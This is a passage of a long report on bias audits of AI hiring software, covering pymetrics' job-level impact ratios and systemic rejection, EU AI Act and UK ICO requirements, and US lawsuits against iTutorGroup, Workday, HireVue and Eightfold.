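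Vendors have practical reasons to prefer the pooled version. It is cheaper, since one audit can serve every client, and it avoids publishing any one client's results. Testing each job separately also has a drawback, because many jobs have too few applicants for a reliable result. Auditors could get around this by publishing the pooled ratio alongside the number of jobs tested and the number that failed. For pymetrics, this would have shown that 82 of 772 jobs failed for Black applicants, without naming any client.

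### The same person rejected everywhere

The pymetrics records also track individuals across applications, which the audits required in New York do not. This matters when many employers buy from one vendor, which Bommasani and colleagues call algorithmic monoculture. If employers use similar models, an applicant who gets a poor result with one is more likely to get a poor result with the others. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, an applicant is rejected for every job they apply to.

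The design of the pymetrics system made this more likely. The company stored an applicant's gameplay and reused it for any further application within 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every job. At least 42 models served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies that used the same model would get the same score from both.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by bad luck alone, so the team needed a baseline. If someone applies for k jobs with selection rates s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, and the decisions are independent of one another, then:

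probability of rejection from every job = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

If the models recommend half the applicants for each job, the baseline rate of rejection from every job is 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, for four applications and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, for ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from the actual selection rates of the jobs each person had applied for. Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline for every number of applications they examined. Among people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% from all ten.

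The 4% in the paper's abstract represents only about 21 of the 522 applicants who applied for exactly ten jobs. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were rejected everywhere. In the four years, 84% of applicants applied for only one pymetrics job.

For comparison, the team ran the same calculation on a field experiment from 2019 to 2021, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Overall, the results differed from the baseline by no more than chance would produce. Among fictitious applicants with three applications, for example, 41.6% got no response from any employer, against a prediction of 43.8%. Some of those companies probably used screening software too, but not all from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess rejections may be specific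 to screening by a single provider.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants' résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality. Ten recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidate, so the rejections would exceed the baseline even without a monoculture. The team would need to know how capable the applicants were to separate the effect of a monoculture from that of applicant quality, and it acknowledges that lacking this information affects its finding on systemic rejection. The shared models and reused gameplay make it very plausible that the vendor's system contributed, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

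The team also asked whether people could avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the team then limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter might consider, so finding a job could take many more applications.

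### Who pays and who chooses the question

pymetrics paid for the Northeastern audit, and the auditors took unusual care over the conflict of interest. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the team delivered its findings, so payment could not depend on the result. The team kept its test methods secret from the company and retained the right to publish bad news, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract and the budget for anyone to read.

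Wilson and colleagues considered working unpaid but decided against it. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, only people with other income could do them, and graduate students would end up working without pay. Their arrangement removes the most direct incentive but not the hope of future contracts, which matters more for a commercial firm that depends on audits for its income than for a university department.

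The company still had some influence over what the public learned. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to a footnote they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. At the company's request, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed the section on model training from their separate final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, to protect trade secrets.

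The agreed scope affected the outcome more than the payment did. In 2020 pymetrics already had records of how real applicants had fared with its deployed models. An audit of those records, job by job, might have uncovered some of the failures that Bommasani and colleagues reported six years later. Under the contract, a capable and honest team instead examined a question that pymetrics had good reason to think it could answer well. Wilson and colleagues partly credit the audit's success to the company having already documented practices that outsiders could check.

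A better-known audit, of the video-interview company HireVue, raises the same issue. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced the result in January 2021. It publicised the audit as confirmation that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit had examined only ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, so an employer that bought a custom assessment for experienced staff could learn little from it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early public audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them. It concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own" and called for standards with regulatory oversight.

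Developers can also influence a result by choosing what to test. If a model would recommend 50% of white applicants and 39% of Black applicants in the long run, its true ratio is 0.78. In a sample of 2,000 people from each group, the measured ratio would still reach the passing mark of 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time. A vendor that drew ten such samples would have a 94% chance of at least one pass and could give that sample to the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues warn about this "discrimination-hacking", which an auditor who sees only the chosen sample cannot detect.

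A milder version can happen without bad intent. pymetrics compared many combinations of measures on its bias group, looking for an accurate model with little bias. Some of the winning model's advantage is likely to be luck, so its ratio will tend to be a little worse among new people. The usual remedy is a final test on people who were not used in the search, but pymetrics appears to have used the bias group for both the search and the test. With more than 10,000 people in the group, the effect should be small, and it cannot account for gaps of 29 percentage points.

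Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice because its published audits had found no measurable bias. She said employers tend to take such findings at face value. When the hiring-software company Harver bought pymetrics in August 2022, it described pymetrics in its announcement as "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments" (Harver, 2022). Harver did not reply when Lichtenberg (2026) asked about the new findings for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and it does not appear to have responded publicly since.

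The vendor's silence leaves open whether its current product has the same problem. It may also be a sign of how vendors will treat researchers from now on. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage companies from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race, since the most open vendor now has the best-documented failures. They want legislators to consider making access compulsory, as the European Union has done for researchers who study very large online platforms. They know of no workable way to get comparable records from any other vendor.

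## What European and British regulators require and have found

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors of hiring software to look for bias in their own products, document what they did about it, and show the documents to regulators who ask. It does not require them to publish selection rates or to give researchers access, as Bommasani and colleagues propose. The duties will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Britain's data protection regulator has already inspected several vendors and found that some guessed applicants' race from their names to check for bias.

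### Which tools the Act covers

The Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems, which include software intended for recruiting or selecting people. *Recital 57* explains that such software is classed as high-risk because it may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women, disabled people, and people of certain ages or ethnic origins. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that vendors selling in the EU must comply wherever they are based, including in the United States.

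Under the Act, a tool's classification depends mainly on what the vendor intends it to do. *Employment*, a European Commission web page of worked examples, classifies a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use its rankings as a primary input. New York's law would generally not cover the same tool if an employer gave its rankings no more weight than other criteria.

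The Commission's examples also include tools used before anyone applies, such as software that searches professional networks for candidates or selects which social media users see a job advertisement. A woman who never sees the advertisement is not among the applicants counted in a New York audit, so the audit cannot detect that she was left out.

Some tools are exempt because they have little influence on the outcome. The Commission lists software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership, or checks past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data. It also exempts software that sorts the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. That exemption is harder to defend, because if the software fails to recognise a foreign qualification, recruiters who search for it will not find the applicant, which has much the same effect as a low ranking.

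### What vendors and employers must do

These are the duties that bear most directly on bias:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Vendor | Identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the product's life, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Data governance | Vendor | Examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
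| Documentation | Vendor | Record the test results and the metrics used, including those for potentially discriminatory impacts |
| Logging | Vendor and employer | Build the tool so that it records its operation automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Vendor and employer | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it, and assign trained staff with the authority to do so |
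| Notice | Employer | Tell applicants, and workers' representatives where the tool affects existing staff, that it is in use |

The vendor chooses the thresholds. The Act requires them to suit the tool's purpose but gives no figures. Suppose a vendor's screener advances 50% of men and 42% of women, a ratio of 0.84. The tool would pass if the vendor set the minimum ratio at 0.8, but the vendor would have to change it if the minimum were 0.9. The logs may not show such a gap, because they need not record anyone's sex or race.

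Employers have lighter duties. Privacy-Web's Dutch guide, *Inzet AI bij werving en selectie*, lists them: employers must follow the vendor's instructions, including on human supervision, use input data relevant to the tool's purpose, and report increased risks. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk tool, but most private employers need not. No employer has to calculate selection rates for its own applicants. A vendor could therefore test its product properly and still miss a gap in selection rates at one employer, as happened with many pymetrics jobs.

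### Who checks the vendor

For most high-risk uses on the list, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself. It reviews its own documentation, declares that the product complies, and puts the CE mark on it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that only biometric systems on this list can currently require an outside assessor. New York, by contrast, requires an auditor with no stake in the product.

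The Act is stricter than New York's law in other respects. It requires vendors to act when they find a bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whereas New York doesn't require employers to act on a low impact ratio. National authorities can demand the vendor's documentation, and fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. New York's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

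Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents through the authority that supervises the product. The authority must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the vendor or employer. An equality body that suspected a CV screener of rejecting too many women could therefore read the vendor's bias tests without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. But it would see only the tests the vendor had chosen to run, and if those tests pooled data from all the vendor's clients, they might not reveal a problem.

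The public will see much less. Vendors must enter their high-risk products in an EU database, along with the instructions for use, which must describe the tool's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Some vendors may publish useful figures this way, but the wording doesn't require them to publish selection rates among real applicants, and a vendor could describe performance by giving only the tool's accuracy.

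### A deadline that moved by 16 months

The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the amending regulation, which came into force on July 27, 2026, moved it to December 2, 2027. Guides written before the change, such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, give the earlier date. Products with a built-in high-risk system, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, which is why the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

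Many existing tools may remain exempt for longer. The duties apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's preamble that this exemption covers the whole product line, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a screener in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the new requirements. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

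This exemption suits a fixed product better than a language-model screener, whose vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. Replacing the model looks like a significant change, since it can alter every score, but a vendor could argue that the product's design is unchanged, and the regulation contains no test for settling the question. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to delay improvements, including those to fairness, that would bring an old product under the Act.

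Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. A vendor that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still described the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise vendors as delayed. A standard on bias could specify which groups vendors should compare and which measures they should use. Without one, two vendors can examine the same data by different methods and both declare that they comply.

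The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, they were due by February 2. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, and the public had until June 23 to comment. The draft covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

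### Discrimination law without a four-fifths rule

European employers are already liable for discriminatory software under older equality laws, whatever happens to the AI Act. These laws forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of adverse impact. It occurs when a neutral-looking practice would put people of one sex or ethnic origin, or members of another protected group, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU.

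The laws set no numerical threshold, and courts have sometimes taken small gaps seriously. In *Seymour-Smith*, British workers challenged a rule that protected people from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would not indicate adverse impact under the American four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A majority of Britain's highest court then found that the gap had persisted and did count, but the court accepted the government's justification for the rule.

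A European claimant can also rely on evidence other than statistics if it suggests a disadvantage. This helps applicants who cannot see how a tool treated anyone else. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, without an interview, and she asked for information about the person it had hired. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to the information, but that a court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. A court might treat an employer's refusal to explain how its software works the same way.

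Because of this flexibility, a vendor cannot be sure it has passed. Vendors have partly made up for this by using the American rule, which has no official standing in Europe.

### The missing data on race

Calculating an impact ratio requires a record of each applicant's group. Sex and age are fairly easy to record because European data protection law treats both as ordinary personal data. Racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories", which organisations may use only under specific exceptions. Many employers in the EU never ask applicants about race, although British employers ask more often. Countries such as France and Germany do not record race in their censuses.

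If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants and nobody has recorded their race, the auditor can calculate only the overall rate, 30%. The limits that Gerchick and colleagues calculated for missing answers in New York do not help here, because calculating them requires data from applicants who did answer.

The amended AI Act tries to make collection easier by letting vendors of high-risk systems use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Employers may do the same under similar conditions. The European Parliament and Council brought this permission into effect before the duties on high-risk systems so that vendors could prepare. But the regulation expressly does not oblige employers to look for bias, so an employer that does not want to know whether its tools are biased has no reason to start collecting the data.

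The conditions could also make independent audits harder:

- The vendor must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data.
- The vendor must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The first condition could lead vendors to test on invented applicants, which reveals little about how a tool treats real ones. Read literally, the second would stop a vendor from using this permission to give an outside auditor each applicant's race, information that pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues. University researchers might be able to use a separate exception for scientific research. The third makes it hard to recheck the result years later. All three protect applicants, who have good reason to worry about a company keeping a list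 of their ethnic origins, but they leave the vendor as the main judge of its own product.

### What the British audits found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, audited companies that build or supply AI recruitment tools. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read their policies and technical documents and interviewed staff. The tools included candidate search engines, CV scoring, games and video interview analysis.

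The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The audited companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3% in part. These figures cover everything from data security to contracts, so they are not a count of biased tools. The ICO did not name the companies, so an employer cannot tell from the report whether its own supplier was among those with problems. The chapter on fairness contains no selection rates or impact ratios.

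Many vendors tested for bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum, and could describe changes they had made after finding a gap. Some reduced the weight of a measure that disadvantaged one group, much as pymetrics did. Others removed demographic details and likely proxies from applications but did not measure the results. One vendor had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random". The ICO considered this insufficient for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement, though the vendor's tool only gave recruiters indicative grades.

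Several vendors had no demographic data from applicants, so they inferred sex and ethnicity, often from the name alone. They could not reliably distinguish groups within broad categories such as white, Black and Asian, and they could not estimate traits such as disability at all. The ICO concluded that inferred data are not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and found that vendors often created them without a lawful basis or the applicant's knowledge.

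A constructed example shows how wrong guesses can hide a gap. Suppose a tool advances 50% of 8,000 white applicants and 35% of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor's software guesses race from names. It labels 400 of the Black applicants as white and 400 of the white applicants as Black:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50.0% |
| Black | 1,000 | 350 | 35.0% |
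| Labelled white | 8,000 | 3,940 | 49.3% |
| Labelled Black | 1,000 | 410 | 41.0% |

The measured ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes. The software mislabelled only 5% of white applicants, but those applicants make up 40% of the people it labelled Black. The example assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool penalised names that sound Black, the software would label the people with those names correctly, and the measured ratio would reflect more of the gap.

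One company ran a search tool over a large database of profiles collected from networking sites and data vendors, and let recruiters filter candidates in or out by inferred sex and ethnicity. A recruiter who used the filter to exclude women would be discriminating directly, and no analysis of the ranking algorithm would reveal it. The company had left bias testing to an outside organisation, which used only artificial data.

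The ICO recommends that vendors ask applicants for their demographic details in an optional survey after the recruitment process, which is more accurate than guessing. It also considered whether vendors could reuse the equality monitoring data that employers collect from new staff. This would also be more accurate than guessing, but it would probably break the rule against using data for a new purpose. It would also be of limited use, because the data excludes rejected applicants.

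Almost all these findings concern how vendors tested their tools, and they include little about how the tools treated applicants. The vendors said their products only supported human recruiters, and the ICO advised recruiters not to reject people solely on a score. But the auditors examined suppliers, so they could not establish how often recruiters followed that advice. They also excluded biometric tools, such as emotion detection, and generative AI, which language-model screeners use.

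The ICO later returned to companies with serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had begun to make the changes. ICO (2024) announced a set of questions for employers to ask before they buy a tool. The ICO's *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024) invited developers and recruiters to a January 2025 webinar on the findings. In June 2025 the ICO named automated decisions in recruitment as a priority in its AI and biometrics strategy.

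### Public findings of bias in Europe

Some of the clearest European findings about algorithms and work came from outsiders' complaints and concern tools other than CV screeners. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements without targeting either sex and recorded who saw them. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither body needed the race or sex of every applicant, because Facebook's own reports gave the share of men and women who had seen each advertisement.

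In December 2020 an Italian court ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose algorithm gave riders with better reliability scores earlier access to shifts. The algorithm lowered a rider's score for missing a booked shift, whatever the reason, so it treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who simply did not turn up. The court found this discriminatory based on the algorithm's design alone. A bias audit by sex and race would probably have missed the problem, since neither trait was the source of the unfairness.

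The study of Barcelona's public employment agency is unusual in reporting ratios from a real European hiring process, since researchers can seldom get such records. FINDHR, a research project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring that the EU funded from 2022 to 2025, asked people to donate their CVs so that it could generate synthetic ones for testing. Researchers can use both kinds of CV to develop and compare methods of detecting bias, but the CVs cannot show whom a particular employer's software has rejected.

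## What lawsuits and complaints have brought to light

pymetrics gave researchers its records by agreement, and employers in New York largely decide for themselves which audits to post. A lawsuit can reach further, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and data before trial, a stage called discovery. Even so, the public record of lawsuits over hiring software consists mostly of allegations. Judges have let claims go forward and one company has settled, but no US court appears to have held after a trial that a hiring algorithm discriminated.

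### A rule that rejected older applicants

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. One applicant noticed because she applied with her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection, then applied again with a later date and otherwise identical details. The company offered her an interview.

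In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 and adopt new anti-discrimination policies. It denied wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the case without a finding by the court.

A New York audit would probably have missed the rule, because it compares applicants by sex and race but not by age. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and in each group 8% are aged 55 to 59 and 7% are 60 or over. If the software rejects only women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, it passes 850 women and 930 men, a ratio of 0.91. That gap would be statistically significant (z = 5.7), but the city's rules do not require a significance test. An audit by age would have shown a selection rate of zero for applicants aged 60 or over.

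The employer might not have needed an audit, because the city's rules cover tools in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. According to the EEOC, a person had written two cutoffs into this employer's tool.

### The claims against Workday

The largest case concerns Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. His lawyers argue that his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have signalled his race.

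A run of rejections like this is weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers. Among millions of applicants with unequal qualifications, this would happen to some people even if the software were fair, so the plaintiffs need selection rates for whole groups.

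They challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a résumé and a job posting, compares them, and grades the match from "strong" to "low", so it resembles older résumé matching software more than a language-model screener. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

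Mobley's complaint also alleged that Workday's platform used pymetrics assessments. Workday replied in court, without offering evidence, that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' tools.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday says it is none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the ruling as allowing "novel claims". Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, which left the case resting on disparate impact.

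Lin reasoned that a software vendor is not liable as an agent if its product only carries out an employer's instructions. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest, for example, the maker of the spreadsheet software would not be liable. Lin distinguished Workday's tools because Mobley alleged that they took part in the hiring decision by recommending some candidates over others.

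In June 2026 Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs in other states. She relied on the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is. One plaintiff can also still argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave.

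Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring. She dismissed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, not because of the evidence. In all these rulings, she assumed for the sake of argument that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

### The age claim

The age claim has gone furthest. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join. To belong to the group, a person must have applied since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", which Lin defined in three parts:

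- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The judge left the two sides to settle which grades count as a recommendation, so someone graded "good" might or might not qualify. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and warned that hundreds of millions of people might join. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined.

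Preliminary certification requires little more than a plausible claim, a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". The claim also faces a legal risk because federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have held that the disparate-impact rule in the age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants. Those decisions do not bind courts in California.

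### What the plaintiffs have obtained

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| List of employers that had switched on AI features | Plaintiffs received a customer list in October 2025 |
| Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Refused as confidential legal advice |
| Records of applicants to Workday's customers | Refused, because the customers control them |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Ordered in May 2026 |
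| Applicants' ages | Missing from the data obtained, according to Workday |

HR Dive reports that Workday tried to leave out people whom only the HiredScore features had assessed, but Lin ordered it to include on its customer list the employers that used those features. The plaintiffs then made little use of the list for months. Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had not sent any subpoenas to employers and appeared not to have opened some of the documents for months.

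The applicant records matter most, because impact ratios depend on them. Workday stores the records, but CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's contracts make them the customers' property. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery in the case, ruled that Workday therefore did not have to produce them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this between themselves.

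Beeler considered the workforce reports relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show whether the company knew of disparities. But they are a modest substitute, because they cover only one employer and count its employees by race and sex without showing whom the software rejected.

### Where the case stood in late 2026

In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, so that each person would have to sue alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give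 an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

If Workday's description is right, nearly four years of litigation have not produced an impact ratio by age for its tools. The lack of a ratio doesn't show that the tools are free of age bias. In 2025 Lin suggested that graduation years or work history could be used to estimate missing ages, though the estimates would be rough.

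Workday's comparison of employers that did and didn't use the challenged features is also weaker evidence than it seems. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their declarations would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

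Workday also argues that its features use different training data, that each customer configures them, and that a court could judge its role only job by job. These points may help it defeat a class action, but they are also good reasons not to rely on pooled audits. The plaintiffs need a common policy to sue together, but statistics pooled across employers could hide the gaps they want to prove.

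### Bias tests as confidential legal advice

Workday has said publicly that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In court, however, it has kept its tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential under attorney-client privilege, which protects communications made to obtain legal advice.

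Privilege does not normally cover facts, and the plaintiffs argued that test code and results were engineering work. Beeler disagreed because a Workday lawyer had declared that the company's attorneys chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that no regulator had received the results. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its tests in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing 2023 Spotlight test data with an outside auditor. Beeler rejected both arguments, and Lin upheld the ruling on June 24.

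Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that Workday kept the privilege partly because it had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased. If it used good results to defend itself, it could lose this protection and have to disclose the data behind them. So far, it has mainly argued that employers make the decisions and that the plaintiffs cannot show its AI scored them.

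The ruling does not make every audit secret. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) states that privilege protects the lawyers' analysis but not raw data or reports to regulators. A company could therefore lawfully run a thorough test through its lawyers and a narrower one for publication.

### Complaints that do not depend on selection rates

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. They acted for a Deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. She says that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue video interview and then rejected her, with feedback that she should practise "active listening".

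The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition works less well for Deaf speakers and for people with some accents and dialects. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI assessment in that interview. Neither agency appears to have announced a finding. The EEOC has since stopped investigating disparate impact, but that does not end the claim that Intuit refused an accommodation.

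New York's audits leave out disability, and adding it would not necessarily expose a problem like a captioning failure, which might affect three people among thousands of applicants, too few for a meaningful ratio. An accommodation claim doesn't require statistics, because it depends on whether the employer gave a particular applicant the help she needed.

In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California under laws written for credit reports and background checks. They allege that Eightfold compiled and scored profiles of applicants without telling them. The case was still pending in late November, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether those laws cover Eightfold's scores. The company denies wrongdoing and says it uses data that candidates or its customers provide.

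The applicants suing Eightfold do not have to prove discrimination. If they win, Eightfold and its customers might have to notify applicants, show them their reports and let them dispute errors. An applicant who scored 1.5 out of 5 could then find out, for example, that the software had missed two years of her experience. New York's law entitles her to be told that a tool is in use, but not to see her score.

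### What an audit is worth in court

A low published ratio can help rejected applicants sue, but a good ratio protects the employer less than vendors imply in their advertising. A legal claim concerns a particular practice, and the audit may have measured something broader.

The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state used a written exam to screen candidates for promotion, and 54% of Black candidates passed compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that the final result made up for the exam. The Court rejected this argument because the law protects the individuals whom the exam eliminated. An employer could likewise lose a case about one job even if its pooled audit shows a ratio of 0.97.

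CDF Labor Law warns that a court or agency may infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep data on it. That inference comes from the 1978 Guidelines, so it may weaken if the EEOC rescinds them.

Some states now say what weight testing should have:

| State | Main rule | What testing counts for |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since October 2025, rules apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems | Testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence |
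| Connecticut | Since October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | The state's human rights commission may consider it |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI with a discriminatory effect | No special weight |
| New Jersey | Since December 2025, rules set out how disparate-impact law applies, including to automated tools | No audit required; the employer must justify a tool with a disparate impact |

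California's rule is the most detailed. It makes anti-bias testing relevant to both a claim and the employer's defence, including the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them. Under this wording, an employer whose audit used random scores should have almost no useful evidence, while one that found a ratio of 0.6, replaced the tool and tested again would have much better evidence. The rule does not guarantee that either employer would win. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) reported that state lawmakers were also advancing bills with testing requirements.

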